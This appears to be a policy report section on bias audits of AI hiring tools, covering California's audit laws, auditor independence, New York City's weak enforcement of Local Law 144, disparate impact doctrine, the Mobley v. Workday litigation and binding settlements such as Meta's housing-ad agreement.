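Supporters included groups with different interests. The privacy group Oakland Privacy told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a register would help companies find auditors for the first time, according to the analysis *AB 1405* (2025). Eticas, an auditing firm that might gain business from SB 813, backed that bill. OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them, although Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward a system with more required audits.

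Industry associations opposed the laws. BSA, which represents software companies, said the laws "put the cart before the horse" because national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, another trade group, warned of conflicting state rules and pointed to related proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could have enough expertise for every industry, an objection that no longer applied once the legislature removed the commission.

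The worry about standards is fair, because AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, and an auditor of hiring software may find few that settle questions such as whether to pool jobs. But business groups had earlier opposed mandatory audits partly because nobody regulated the auditors, and the Assembly committee saw the lack of a framework for regulating them as the main obstacle to requiring audits. Lawmakers who wait for the profession to mature before regulating it could wait a long time if no law creates steady demand for its work.

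### How independent an auditor must be

New York City's rules define an independent auditor as one who can exercise "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who has used, developed or distributed the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. California's rules are more detailed, but the legislature relaxed them. The 2025 version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

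A third approach, used in international standards, is to have another organization check the auditor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for firms that certify companies' management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. An accreditation body can assess a certifier against these standards and withdraw its accreditation if the certifier doesn't meet them.

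| | New York City | California from 2029 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the audited company | Allowed | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed, but recognized as a threat to impartiality |
| Auditing one's own work | Banned for a tool the auditor used, developed or distributed | Banned for work the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated | Banned after consulting on the system, usually for two years |
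| Auditor's staff who used to work for the company | No set waiting period | 12 months if they had a material role in the matter under audit | Usually two years if they consulted on the system |
| Check on the auditor | No license or register | Public register and investigation of complaints | Assessment by an accreditation body |

All three let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment removed. Under that arrangement, Gujarat's pollution auditors also needed the regulator's approval to work, but most still reported what their clients wanted. A register can exclude an auditor after somebody proves misconduct, but an auditor who reports honestly still risks losing clients.

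International certification is also a weak check on bias. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard these firms certify AI companies against, covers how a company manages AI, including whether it assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them, so a company can meet it and still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.7.

### The case for audits with the company's help

Despite these conflicts of interest, auditors need the company's cooperation for some tests. The auditors of pymetrics, for example, could read its source code. An internal team can also test a model every week and see the designs that developers rejected. It can fix a disparity before any applicant encounters it, whereas a published audit usually comes after applicants have been affected.

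Privacy and trade secrets are also legitimate concerns. Goyal and colleagues point out that even people with only black-box access can copy a model's characteristics or extract some of its training data. A company can share sensitive material under a contract that requires the auditor to protect it.

Internal audits would be more useful to a regulator if companies had to keep the results, including bad ones, and hand them over on request. But a company may then test less, for fear that its records will be used against it. A law could reduce that fear by giving the company credit for problems it finds and promptly corrects, while still holding it responsible for those it finds and ignores.

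### Protecting outside auditors

Outside auditors can choose which product to test, when to test it and what to publish. They also notice problems that companies have missed. In 2020, Twitter users observed that the site's image-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones and women over men. The company, which had the access to check this properly, later confirmed it with its own tests, as the Assembly committee's analysis recounts.

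Independent audits used to carry a risk of prosecution in the United States. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 proposal shaped algorithm auditing, and three colleagues wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination. Some of the tests required fake accounts, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. The researchers feared that breaking those terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so they sued the government. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that breaking the terms was not a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

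Neither ruling stops a company from suing for breach of contract or closing a researcher's accounts. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data volunteers had collected through a browser extension. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. The researchers replied that the volunteers had agreed to take part and that the company was shutting down scrutiny of its advertising.

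*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their products in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws and protecting privacy. A voluntary promise is quick to adopt, but a company could withdraw it after an embarrassing finding. A statute would be more dependable, and could also limit how many fake applications auditors submit and how they use real people's data.

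Legal protection would help researchers who test hiring software less than those who test chatbots, because anyone can open a chatbot account. Researchers usually can't buy a résumé screener, and if they apply for jobs through one, they see only an invitation or a rejection, which may come weeks later and after a recruiter has intervened. To test the tool itself, they would need a right of access as well as protection from lawsuits. A law could require vendors to provide test accounts to researchers whom a regulator, rather than the vendor, has approved.

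## Enforcing an audit mandate in New York City

New York City relies mainly on public complaints to find employers who skip a required audit. The New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews how public agencies perform, examined the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

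### From a complaint to a penalty

Suppose an employer uses an unaudited résumé ranker and rejects an applicant. The employer will face a fine only if the applicant suspects that software was involved and complains, the complaint reaches the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the department's staff establish that the law covers the ranker, and the city brings a case.

Applicants usually have to learn about the ranker from the employer. The law requires notice, but an employer that skipped the audit may well skip the notice too. *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter from the Office of the New York State Comptroller that also summarized this review, reported that applicants often do not know when such tools screen them. An applicant who finds no audit on the employer's website still cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, because the law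 may not apply.

Even an applicant who knows about the tool can report only a missing audit, a missing summary or a missing notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. Applicants can't report bias to the department, because a biased tool does not violate this law. An applicant who suspects discrimination has to go to court or to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

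People can complain online or call 311, the city's helpline. According to RiskTemplate's guide for companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), only three of 12 test calls by the Comptroller's staff reached the right department. Eight went to the state labor department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. With only 12 calls, the true share that reaches the right department could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

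The department received two real complaints in the two years. If only a quarter of complaints get through, that suggests people made about eight attempts, still very few for a city this size. Misdirected calls are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low number. Either few applicants knew enough to complain or few employers broke the law. The department leaned toward the second explanation and told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had not studied why complaints were so rare.

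The department needs expertise to assess the complaints it receives. Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also described an "education-first approach". The department could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department did not do so consistently, even when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

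That decision is often the hardest one. If the employer replies that recruiters give the ranker less weight than an interview, investigators cannot check this from its website. Unless they take the employer's word for it, they have to question recruiters, watch them use the software and compare its rankings with the employer's decisions.

If the department finds a violation, it can seek a fine before an administrative tribunal. Under the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill that became Local Law 144, the city's lawyers can also ask a court to order the employer to comply. The bill's penalty provisions include no compensation for applicants, but applicants keep any existing right to sue.

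### The review of 32 companies

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

Accounts differ on what the figure of 17 refers to. DLA Piper describes 17 potential issues, some of which could involve the same company, while Harmalkar's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* reports problems in more than half of the 32 audits. Nobody has ruled on whether these were violations, but the gap between one and 17 is too large for borderline cases to explain. DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but did not use it.

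The choice of companies was a bigger problem than the quality of the review. According to Timko and Schmidt, the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them because they had published audits. An employer that had published nothing could not appear on the list. The review therefore posed a risk only to employers that had at least tried to comply with the law.

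The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt give the details:

| The department agreed to | The department declined to |
|---|---|
| Clarify how to file a complaint, train staff and track each complaint | Study why it receives so few complaints |
| Consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly | Set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported |
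| Monitor whether employers renew their audits each year | Fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found |
| Use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents | |

The department said that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. This is a reasonable way to enforce many of its other laws, because workers can see when a paycheck is short and have a reason to report it. But rejected applicants don't know how an employer ranked them, so a department that waits for complaints will miss most violations even if it handles every complaint perfectly.

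Much of the public commentary on the review comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Law firms sell compliance advice, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits. Their factual accounts largely agree, but their predictions of tougher enforcement deserve some caution.

### No passing score

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and the department's guidance confirms that employers do not have to act on an audit's results, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5, give the required notices and keep using the tool.

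The penalties can therefore fall on the employer whose tool shows less disparity. Suppose another employer has a tool with a ratio of 0.95 but posts its audit late, after using the tool for 30 days. It could owe $44,000 ($500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29), while the employer with the ratio of 0.5 would owe nothing.

Defenders of this design can argue that the law was meant to inform people and that discrimination law deals with the harm. Publicity may also change behavior without fines. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. But avoiding the tools does not depend on whether they are biased, so the law may also have discouraged the use of fair ones.

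### What it costs to comply or ignore the law

The following comparison shows how strong an employer's financial reason to hide a poor ratio might be. It makes four assumptions:

- The employer uses a covered tool on 250 days a year.
- An audit costs $20,000. Prices vary, and this figure is only an illustration.
- Publishing the poor ratio adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a discrimination case that would cost the employer $1 million.
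- If the city catches the employer without an audit, it imposes a fine for every day of use that year.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audit | $20,000 |
| Added legal risk (2% of $1 million) | $20,000 |
| Total expected cost of complying | $40,000 |
| Fine at the lowest daily rate ($500) | $125,000 |
| Fine at the highest daily rates ($500, then $1,500) | $374,000 |

Complying is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above about 11% (40,000 / 374,000) at the highest penalty rates, or above 32% at the lowest. An employer with a good impact ratio risks little by publishing it, so its only cost is the audit, and those thresholds fall to about 5% and 16%.

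The fines could also be much larger or smaller than in the table. Failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation. If 1,000 candidates received no notice and the city counted each one as a violation, it could add between $500,000 and $1.5 million in fines. But if it charged the employer for only ten days of use, the fine could not exceed $14,000, which is less than the assumed price of the audit.

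The comparison leaves out some consequences of ignoring the law. A court could still order the employer to have the audit done, and a rejected applicant can sue even if the employer has published no ratio. Even without these consequences, the fines on paper are large enough to matter to most employers, but detection is the weak point. An employer that published nothing seems to have had almost no chance of being caught in the first two years.

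### What changed in 2026

Samuel Levine took over the department around the start of 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Since taking over, he has brought or settled many cases, but there are few signs that Local Law 144 is among his priorities.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the council in March that the department had conducted 1,230 investigations the previous year and recovered $38.9 million from Starbucks for violating scheduling rules. Levine's May testimony, which has the same title, described further cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchises, employment agencies and a car dealer. Neither testimony mentioned Local Law 144.

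No fine or court case under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Comptroller had found that enforcement actions were rare, and the department had not checked whether employers fixed the problems afterward.

One reason may be that the department measures success by the money it returns to workers and consumers, which Levine's testimony emphasized. A scheduling or wage case can produce millions of dollars for people the department can identify, while a case over a missing audit produces a fine for the city, and it may be impossible to say which applicants would have got the job.

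The department's authorized headcount rose from 484 in March to 561 in May, but the number of people working there fell from 425 to 409. The city plans to add 181 positions by the 2029 fiscal year. Levine said that the first 77 would help carry out major new laws. That would not include the audit mandate, which has been in force since 2023.

The department has also created a Research and Analytics Division. The division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Its leader plans to use data analysis to strengthen wage and hour enforcement. Analysts who can reconstruct delivery workers' pay could probably also recalculate an impact ratio, but the department has not announced plans for this.

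The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine outlined an AI strategy of enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. His essay, *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI* (Levine, 2026), focuses on personalized prices and wages. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's targets, so an investigation of hiring software would not be surprising.

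The department's promised improvements are hard to verify from outside. In August 2026, its page on the law explained what applicants could report and linked to an online form. But the page listed no outreach events after May 2023 and still had a note that the department "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

### Bills before the council

Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill in May 2026 that responds directly to the Comptroller's review. The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) would create an office of AI oversight within the department. The office would have an online complaint portal and would have to reach out to the public. It could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The bill was in committee in June.

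A dedicated portal would fix the misdirected calls, but it would not help applicants who do not know that software rejected them. It is also unclear whether the office would handle hiring complaints. The bill refers to violations of "consumer protection laws", and the examples Won gave the council were a tenant and a small business owner seeking credit. The council could make this clear by naming Local Law 144 in the bill.

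Another bill, introduced on 12 November, would let the department act faster against businesses that take unfair advantage of consumers, but it would do little for job applicants. The study that Local Law 25 requires might lead to changes. None of these measures would set a passing score or require employers to say whether they use a covered tool.

### Three ways to find missing audits

The simplest reform would be a public repository where employers file each audit and the city keeps every version. Old results would no longer disappear, and the department could see automatically whose annual audit was overdue. But the repository would not help the department find employers that have never filed anything.

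New York is already building something similar for its own software. In December 2025, the council passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that creates an office to review the AI tools city agencies use and publish a directory of them (CDO Magazine, 2025). The package does not cover private employers.

Requiring employers to declare non-use would cover those missing from a repository. Each year, every employer above a certain size that hires in the city would have to state that it uses no such tool, that it has filed an audit, or that it claims an exemption, and why. Failing to file this statement would be a violation. The requirement would create paperwork for thousands of employers that use no screening software, and some that do use it would give false answers.

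Proactive inspection is the best check on false answers. The department could inspect a random sample of employers, follow up federal discrimination complaints that involve hiring software, or ask vendors which employers in the city use their products. Timko and Schmidt note that the law already allows proactive enforcement, so the department could start without waiting for the council. The obstacle is cost. In the example above, even if every inspection uncovered the violation and led to the maximum fine, the department would have to inspect about one in nine covered employers each year to make compliance cheaper than breaking the law for an employer with a poor ratio.

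Declarations would make inspections cheaper by helping the department choose which employers to inspect. It could start with those that claim an exemption for a tool when all of its other customers publish audits. The council would probably have to pass a law to require the declarations, but the department could begin a small program of random inspections with its new staff.

All three reforms would produce more audits, but an employer could still publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using its tool. The council could set a minimum of 0.8, although some fair tools would fail by chance and employers would have more reason to choose data that makes their tools look fair. It could instead require any employer with a low ratio to investigate the cause and publish what it changed. That rule would also need a threshold, but an employer whose fair tool fell below it by chance would have to explain the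 result rather than stop using the tool.

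## Using audit findings in discrimination cases and settlements

An employer that complies with Local Law 144 but keeps using a tool with a low impact ratio may still violate discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, prohibits practices with an unjustified disparate impact. The Supreme Court read the act this way in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

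### The three steps of a disparate impact case

| What must be proved | By whom | What an audit can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | The applicant | Selection rates at the step where the tool acts, for the job in question |
| The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Evidence that scores predict performance in that job |
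| Another practice would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it | The applicant | Test results for other versions of the tool |

A Local Law 144 audit helps only with the first step, and sometimes not even with that. If the published ratio pools data from many employers, a defendant can object that it reveals little about the defendant's own use of the tool. Title VII makes one allowance for opaque hiring processes by letting a court treat the whole process as one practice if an applicant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

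At the second step, an impact ratio doesn't help the employer, who needs a validation study or similar evidence. Age cases are easier to defend because, under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and doesn't have to choose the least harmful method.

Deeper audits matter most at the third step. A vendor that built and rejected fairer versions of its model has the evidence an applicant needs, but the applicant may never learn of it. An employer that received an audit identifying a fairer version but kept the old one would find it hard to deny that it had refused an alternative.

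### Why a ratio does not decide the case

An impact ratio below 0.8 may be due to chance, and even a real disparity is lawful if the employer can justify the practice and the applicant can't show a less discriminatory alternative. Employers can still face discrimination claims when the ratio is above 0.8, as a case against the Boston police shows.

The Boston Police Department dismissed officers whose hair tested positive for drugs. Over eight years, 98.7% of Black officers and cadets passed the test, compared with 99.7% of white ones. The impact ratio is 0.99, but Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the officers had shown a disparate impact because chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Two years later, the same court accepted that the test was related to the job, but sent the case back because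 a jury might find that the city had refused a fairer alternative, such as follow-up urine tests for officers whose hair tested positive.

An employer can face a discrimination claim over one step of its selection process even if the overall results don't disadvantage the group affected. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates didn't help those who had failed. An employer that uses a biased résumé ranker could face the same claim, even if its recruiters compensate for the bias later.

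### Do ratio tests lead to quotas?

Critics of disparate impact law argue that it pushes employers to hire by race. If a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio of selection rates is 0.70. A validation study might cost the employer tens of thousands of dollars, while quietly selecting five more Black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.80 at no cost. President Trump made the critics' argument in Executive Order 14281, which he signed on 23 April 2025, claiming that the threat of liability all but forces businesses to balance their workforces by race.

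The law forbids that shortcut. Selecting the five applicants because they are Black would be intentional discrimination, and the 1991 amendments specifically ban adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because Black candidates did poorly. The court held that before discarding results for that reason, an employer needs a strong basis for believing it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case, and that a low ratio alone is not enough. But it said employers may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it.

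Employers also have lawful ways to respond to a low ratio. They can drop a requirement that has nothing to do with the job, which helps every applicant who lacks it, or keep a requirement and defend it. This is a good answer to the claim that the law requires quotas, but employers may still be tempted to balance their hires in secret. Doing so leaves little trace, so nobody knows how common it is. The quota objection is strongest against a law that sets a minimum ratio and allows no defense. It is weaker against the three-step test, which gives an employer with a valid tool a way to win.

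### The federal retreat

The executive order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Federal agencies have since done the following:

- In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.
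- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that, since 21 July 2026, the regulation has expressly excluded the "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact.
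- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, deleted disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair lending examinations.
- On 8 December 2026, the day it voted to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the EEOC also ended the yearly reports in which large employers state the race and sex of their workers by job category, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

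The lending rule confirmed a change the bureau had already made in practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Such evidence will be rare in cases about lending models, because a model has no motives and may never receive the applicant's race.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact cases under Title VII. They must first complain to the EEOC, which issues a notice allowing them to sue if it closes the complaint. Plaintiffs can also still bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law and under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows such claims.

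Disparate impact claims are less certain in lending because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention effects. Regulation B had recognized the effects test since 1977, and NCLC, a consumer law center, says the CFPB's new, narrower reading of the Act contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading.

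Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines may also have a narrower effect than it appears. Other federal agencies adopted them too, and the EEOC said in its summary of the plan, quoted by the National Law Review, that rescission "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application" of them.

The EEOC's retreat makes evidence harder to obtain. The agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone sues. A rejected applicant can't get those records until a lawsuit is under way and a judge has found the claim plausible. Many state agencies can fill some of this gap because they have their own investigative powers.

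### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US test of these rules for AI hiring products is a private lawsuit against Workday, which has more than 11,500 organizations using its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. In February 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Workday replied that it only supplies software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed Mobley to argue that it was the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that, under this theory, employers had delegated screening to Workday's tools. Lin wrote, as quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, that treating software differently from human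 decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

Mobley had no audit to rely on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin found the claim plausible partly because of the number of rejections and their timing. Some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application, which suggested that no person had read it. That was enough to start a case but would not prove discrimination, since an automatic rejection can rest on a lawful requirement.

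In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. She later included applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. HR Dive reported that Workday had to give a list of the employers that switched on its AI features to an outside administrator, who would check which applicants were eligible.

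Workday lost three further rulings in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive.
- On 22 June, she let claims under California's civil rights law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. It can also apply to applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs say Workday runs the tools from its California headquarters.
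- On 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

These rulings establish that a vendor can be sued over its product, which matters because Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers. None of them decides whether the software discriminates.

### Who has the evidence

The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have had much less success in getting data. They asked for Workday's bias tests and for the records of people who had applied for jobs with its customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026.

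Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, protected the bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and the company had not given the results to any regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday advertised its testing in a public fact sheet, but she replied that mentioning a test outside court does not waive the privilege. According to Favro in *AI Governance*, she did accept that the tests had some value as evidence. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that Lin upheld the decision on 24 June.

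The applicant records belonged to Workday's customers, and its contracts gave it no right to demand them. The plaintiffs had already sent legal demands to some customers, who told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to reach an agreement. She did order Workday to produce the federal reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. The EEOC has now ended one of those reports, so future plaintiffs won't be able to rely on it.

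Workday is now using the lack of data in its defense. On 10 November 2026, it asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that for most of the people who joined, there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from the case contains no ages. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

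Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the AI features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People who join such a lawsuit are mostly those who were rejected, so their reports can't show how often each kind of employer rejected applicants. Records of everyone who applied could show this, but the plaintiffs failed to get those records from Workday.

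Some of the delay was the plaintiffs' fault. In January 2026, Lin said the evidence suggested that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. But the contracts would have obstructed diligent lawyers too. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate rights to their applicant data, scores and bias test results before they buy a tool. A law could require these terms in every contract, so that applicants would at least know whom to ask.

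### How privilege changes what companies test

A company may avoid testing its product for fear of creating evidence against itself. Not knowing about a disparate impact is no defense to a claim, but without test results the applicant's case is harder to prove.

Privilege reduces that fear, because a company whose lawyers direct the testing can look for disparities and fix them without handing the results to its opponents. Houston Harbaugh, which represents employers, treats the *Mobley* decision as a model to follow and recommends keeping privileged tests separate from those done to comply with a regulation. A company could therefore test privately first, then either fix the tool before the public audit or choose the audit period and records that make the tool look best.

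A company that tells the court its tests found no bias may lose privilege over them and have to hand over the underlying data. An audit done to satisfy Local Law 144 would probably not be privileged, because the employer commissions it for compliance and must publish a summary. This lack of privilege is an advantage of mandatory audits over voluntary ones, even where the mandated ratio is crude.

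US lending law has a narrower privilege, which lets a lender keep the results of a voluntary compliance test confidential if it takes appropriate corrective action when the test shows a likely violation. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, and not reviews of existing loan files. A paired test with invented applicants might qualify, but an impact ratio calculated from real decisions would not.

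A safe harbor would limit liability instead of hiding evidence. Massachusetts's equal pay law, for example, gives an employer a defense if it has reviewed its pay in good faith within the past three years and made reasonable progress in closing unjustified gaps. A similar rule for hiring tools could require the employer to test the tool for each job, keep the results, give them to the regulator and correct any disparity it can't justify.

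Privilege keeps existing evidence from rejected applicants, while a safe harbor may leave people who suffered real discrimination without compensation. A safe harbor is better for accountability because the regulator sees the results, but only if the required test is demanding. If a pooled ratio above 0.8 were enough, employers could gain immunity with a test that hides disparities in individual jobs. A compromise would reduce the penalties but still let applicants claim their losses.

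### State rules in Illinois, California and New Jersey

Some states now apply discrimination law to AI explicitly, and they differ in how they treat testing.

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions if doing so has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bans using zip codes as a substitute for protected traits and requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The law doesn't require a bias audit or reward an employer for having one. In a case under the Act, an audit is ordinary evidence that may help either side, depending on the result.

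Under California's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defense. A court can consider the quality, scope and date of the testing, what it found and how the employer responded. The regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

This rule gives employers a better reason to test than immunity would, because a careless test earns little credit and ignoring a bad result counts against them. But privilege complicates it. An employer that wants credit for its testing will probably have to disclose it, while one with poor results may prefer to keep them privileged. The court would then have to decide how much to infer from the employer's silence.

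CDF Labor Law warned in August 2026 that an agency may infer adverse impact if an employer has failed to keep the relevant data. For federal agencies, that inference comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC voted to rescind four months later. States that want to encourage employers to keep records may need to write the inference into their own rules.

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, covering employment, housing, lending and other fields. The rules apply to automated tools, and under the state's earlier guidance, an employer can be liable for a tool that a vendor built. As in Illinois, testing a tool does not give immunity from liability. The rules matter mostly because they keep disparate impact liability in state law now that federal agencies no longer enforce it.

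### Settlements that made a measurement binding

Unlike Local Law 144, a settlement can set a target that the audited system must meet and let a court enforce it. The clearest example is the US Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook. Researchers had bought ads aimed at a broad audience and found that Facebook still delivered them unevenly by race and sex. The department then alleged that Meta's targeting and delivery systems violated the Fair Housing Act.

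Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act and a trivial sum for the company. The settlement's more demanding requirement was a new system to reduce the variance, which is the difference between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that actually saw it. For example, if half of an ad's eligible audience is female but women account for 58% of the times Facebook shows it, the variance is 8%.

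By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing ads covered by the targets when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, an independent reviewer, checked the figures and reported publicly that Meta was meeting the targets. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

These terms fixed in advance the measure, the threshold, the deadline and the reviewer, which an ordinary audit leaves to the company. They also allowed race estimates based on surnames and addresses, which New York City forbids. But the targets did not limit the variance of the remaining 8.3% of ads for sex or the remaining 19.0% for race.

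Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), using only the tools available to ordinary advertisers. They found that it reduced variance, but advertisers paid more per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They criticized the metric because it counts showings instead of people, so ten showings to one woman count the same as one showing to each of ten women. They also noted that Meta could meet the target by showing an ad less often to the favored group, without showing it more often to anyone else. Companies work to improve a metric when it is binding, so the choice of metric matters more than in an audit with no consequences.

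State officials can reach similar agreements without federal help. In July 2025, after the executive order, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending models for disparate impact, and that it had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. Earnest also allegedly rejected some applicants automatically because of their immigration status. No court ruled on the allegations.

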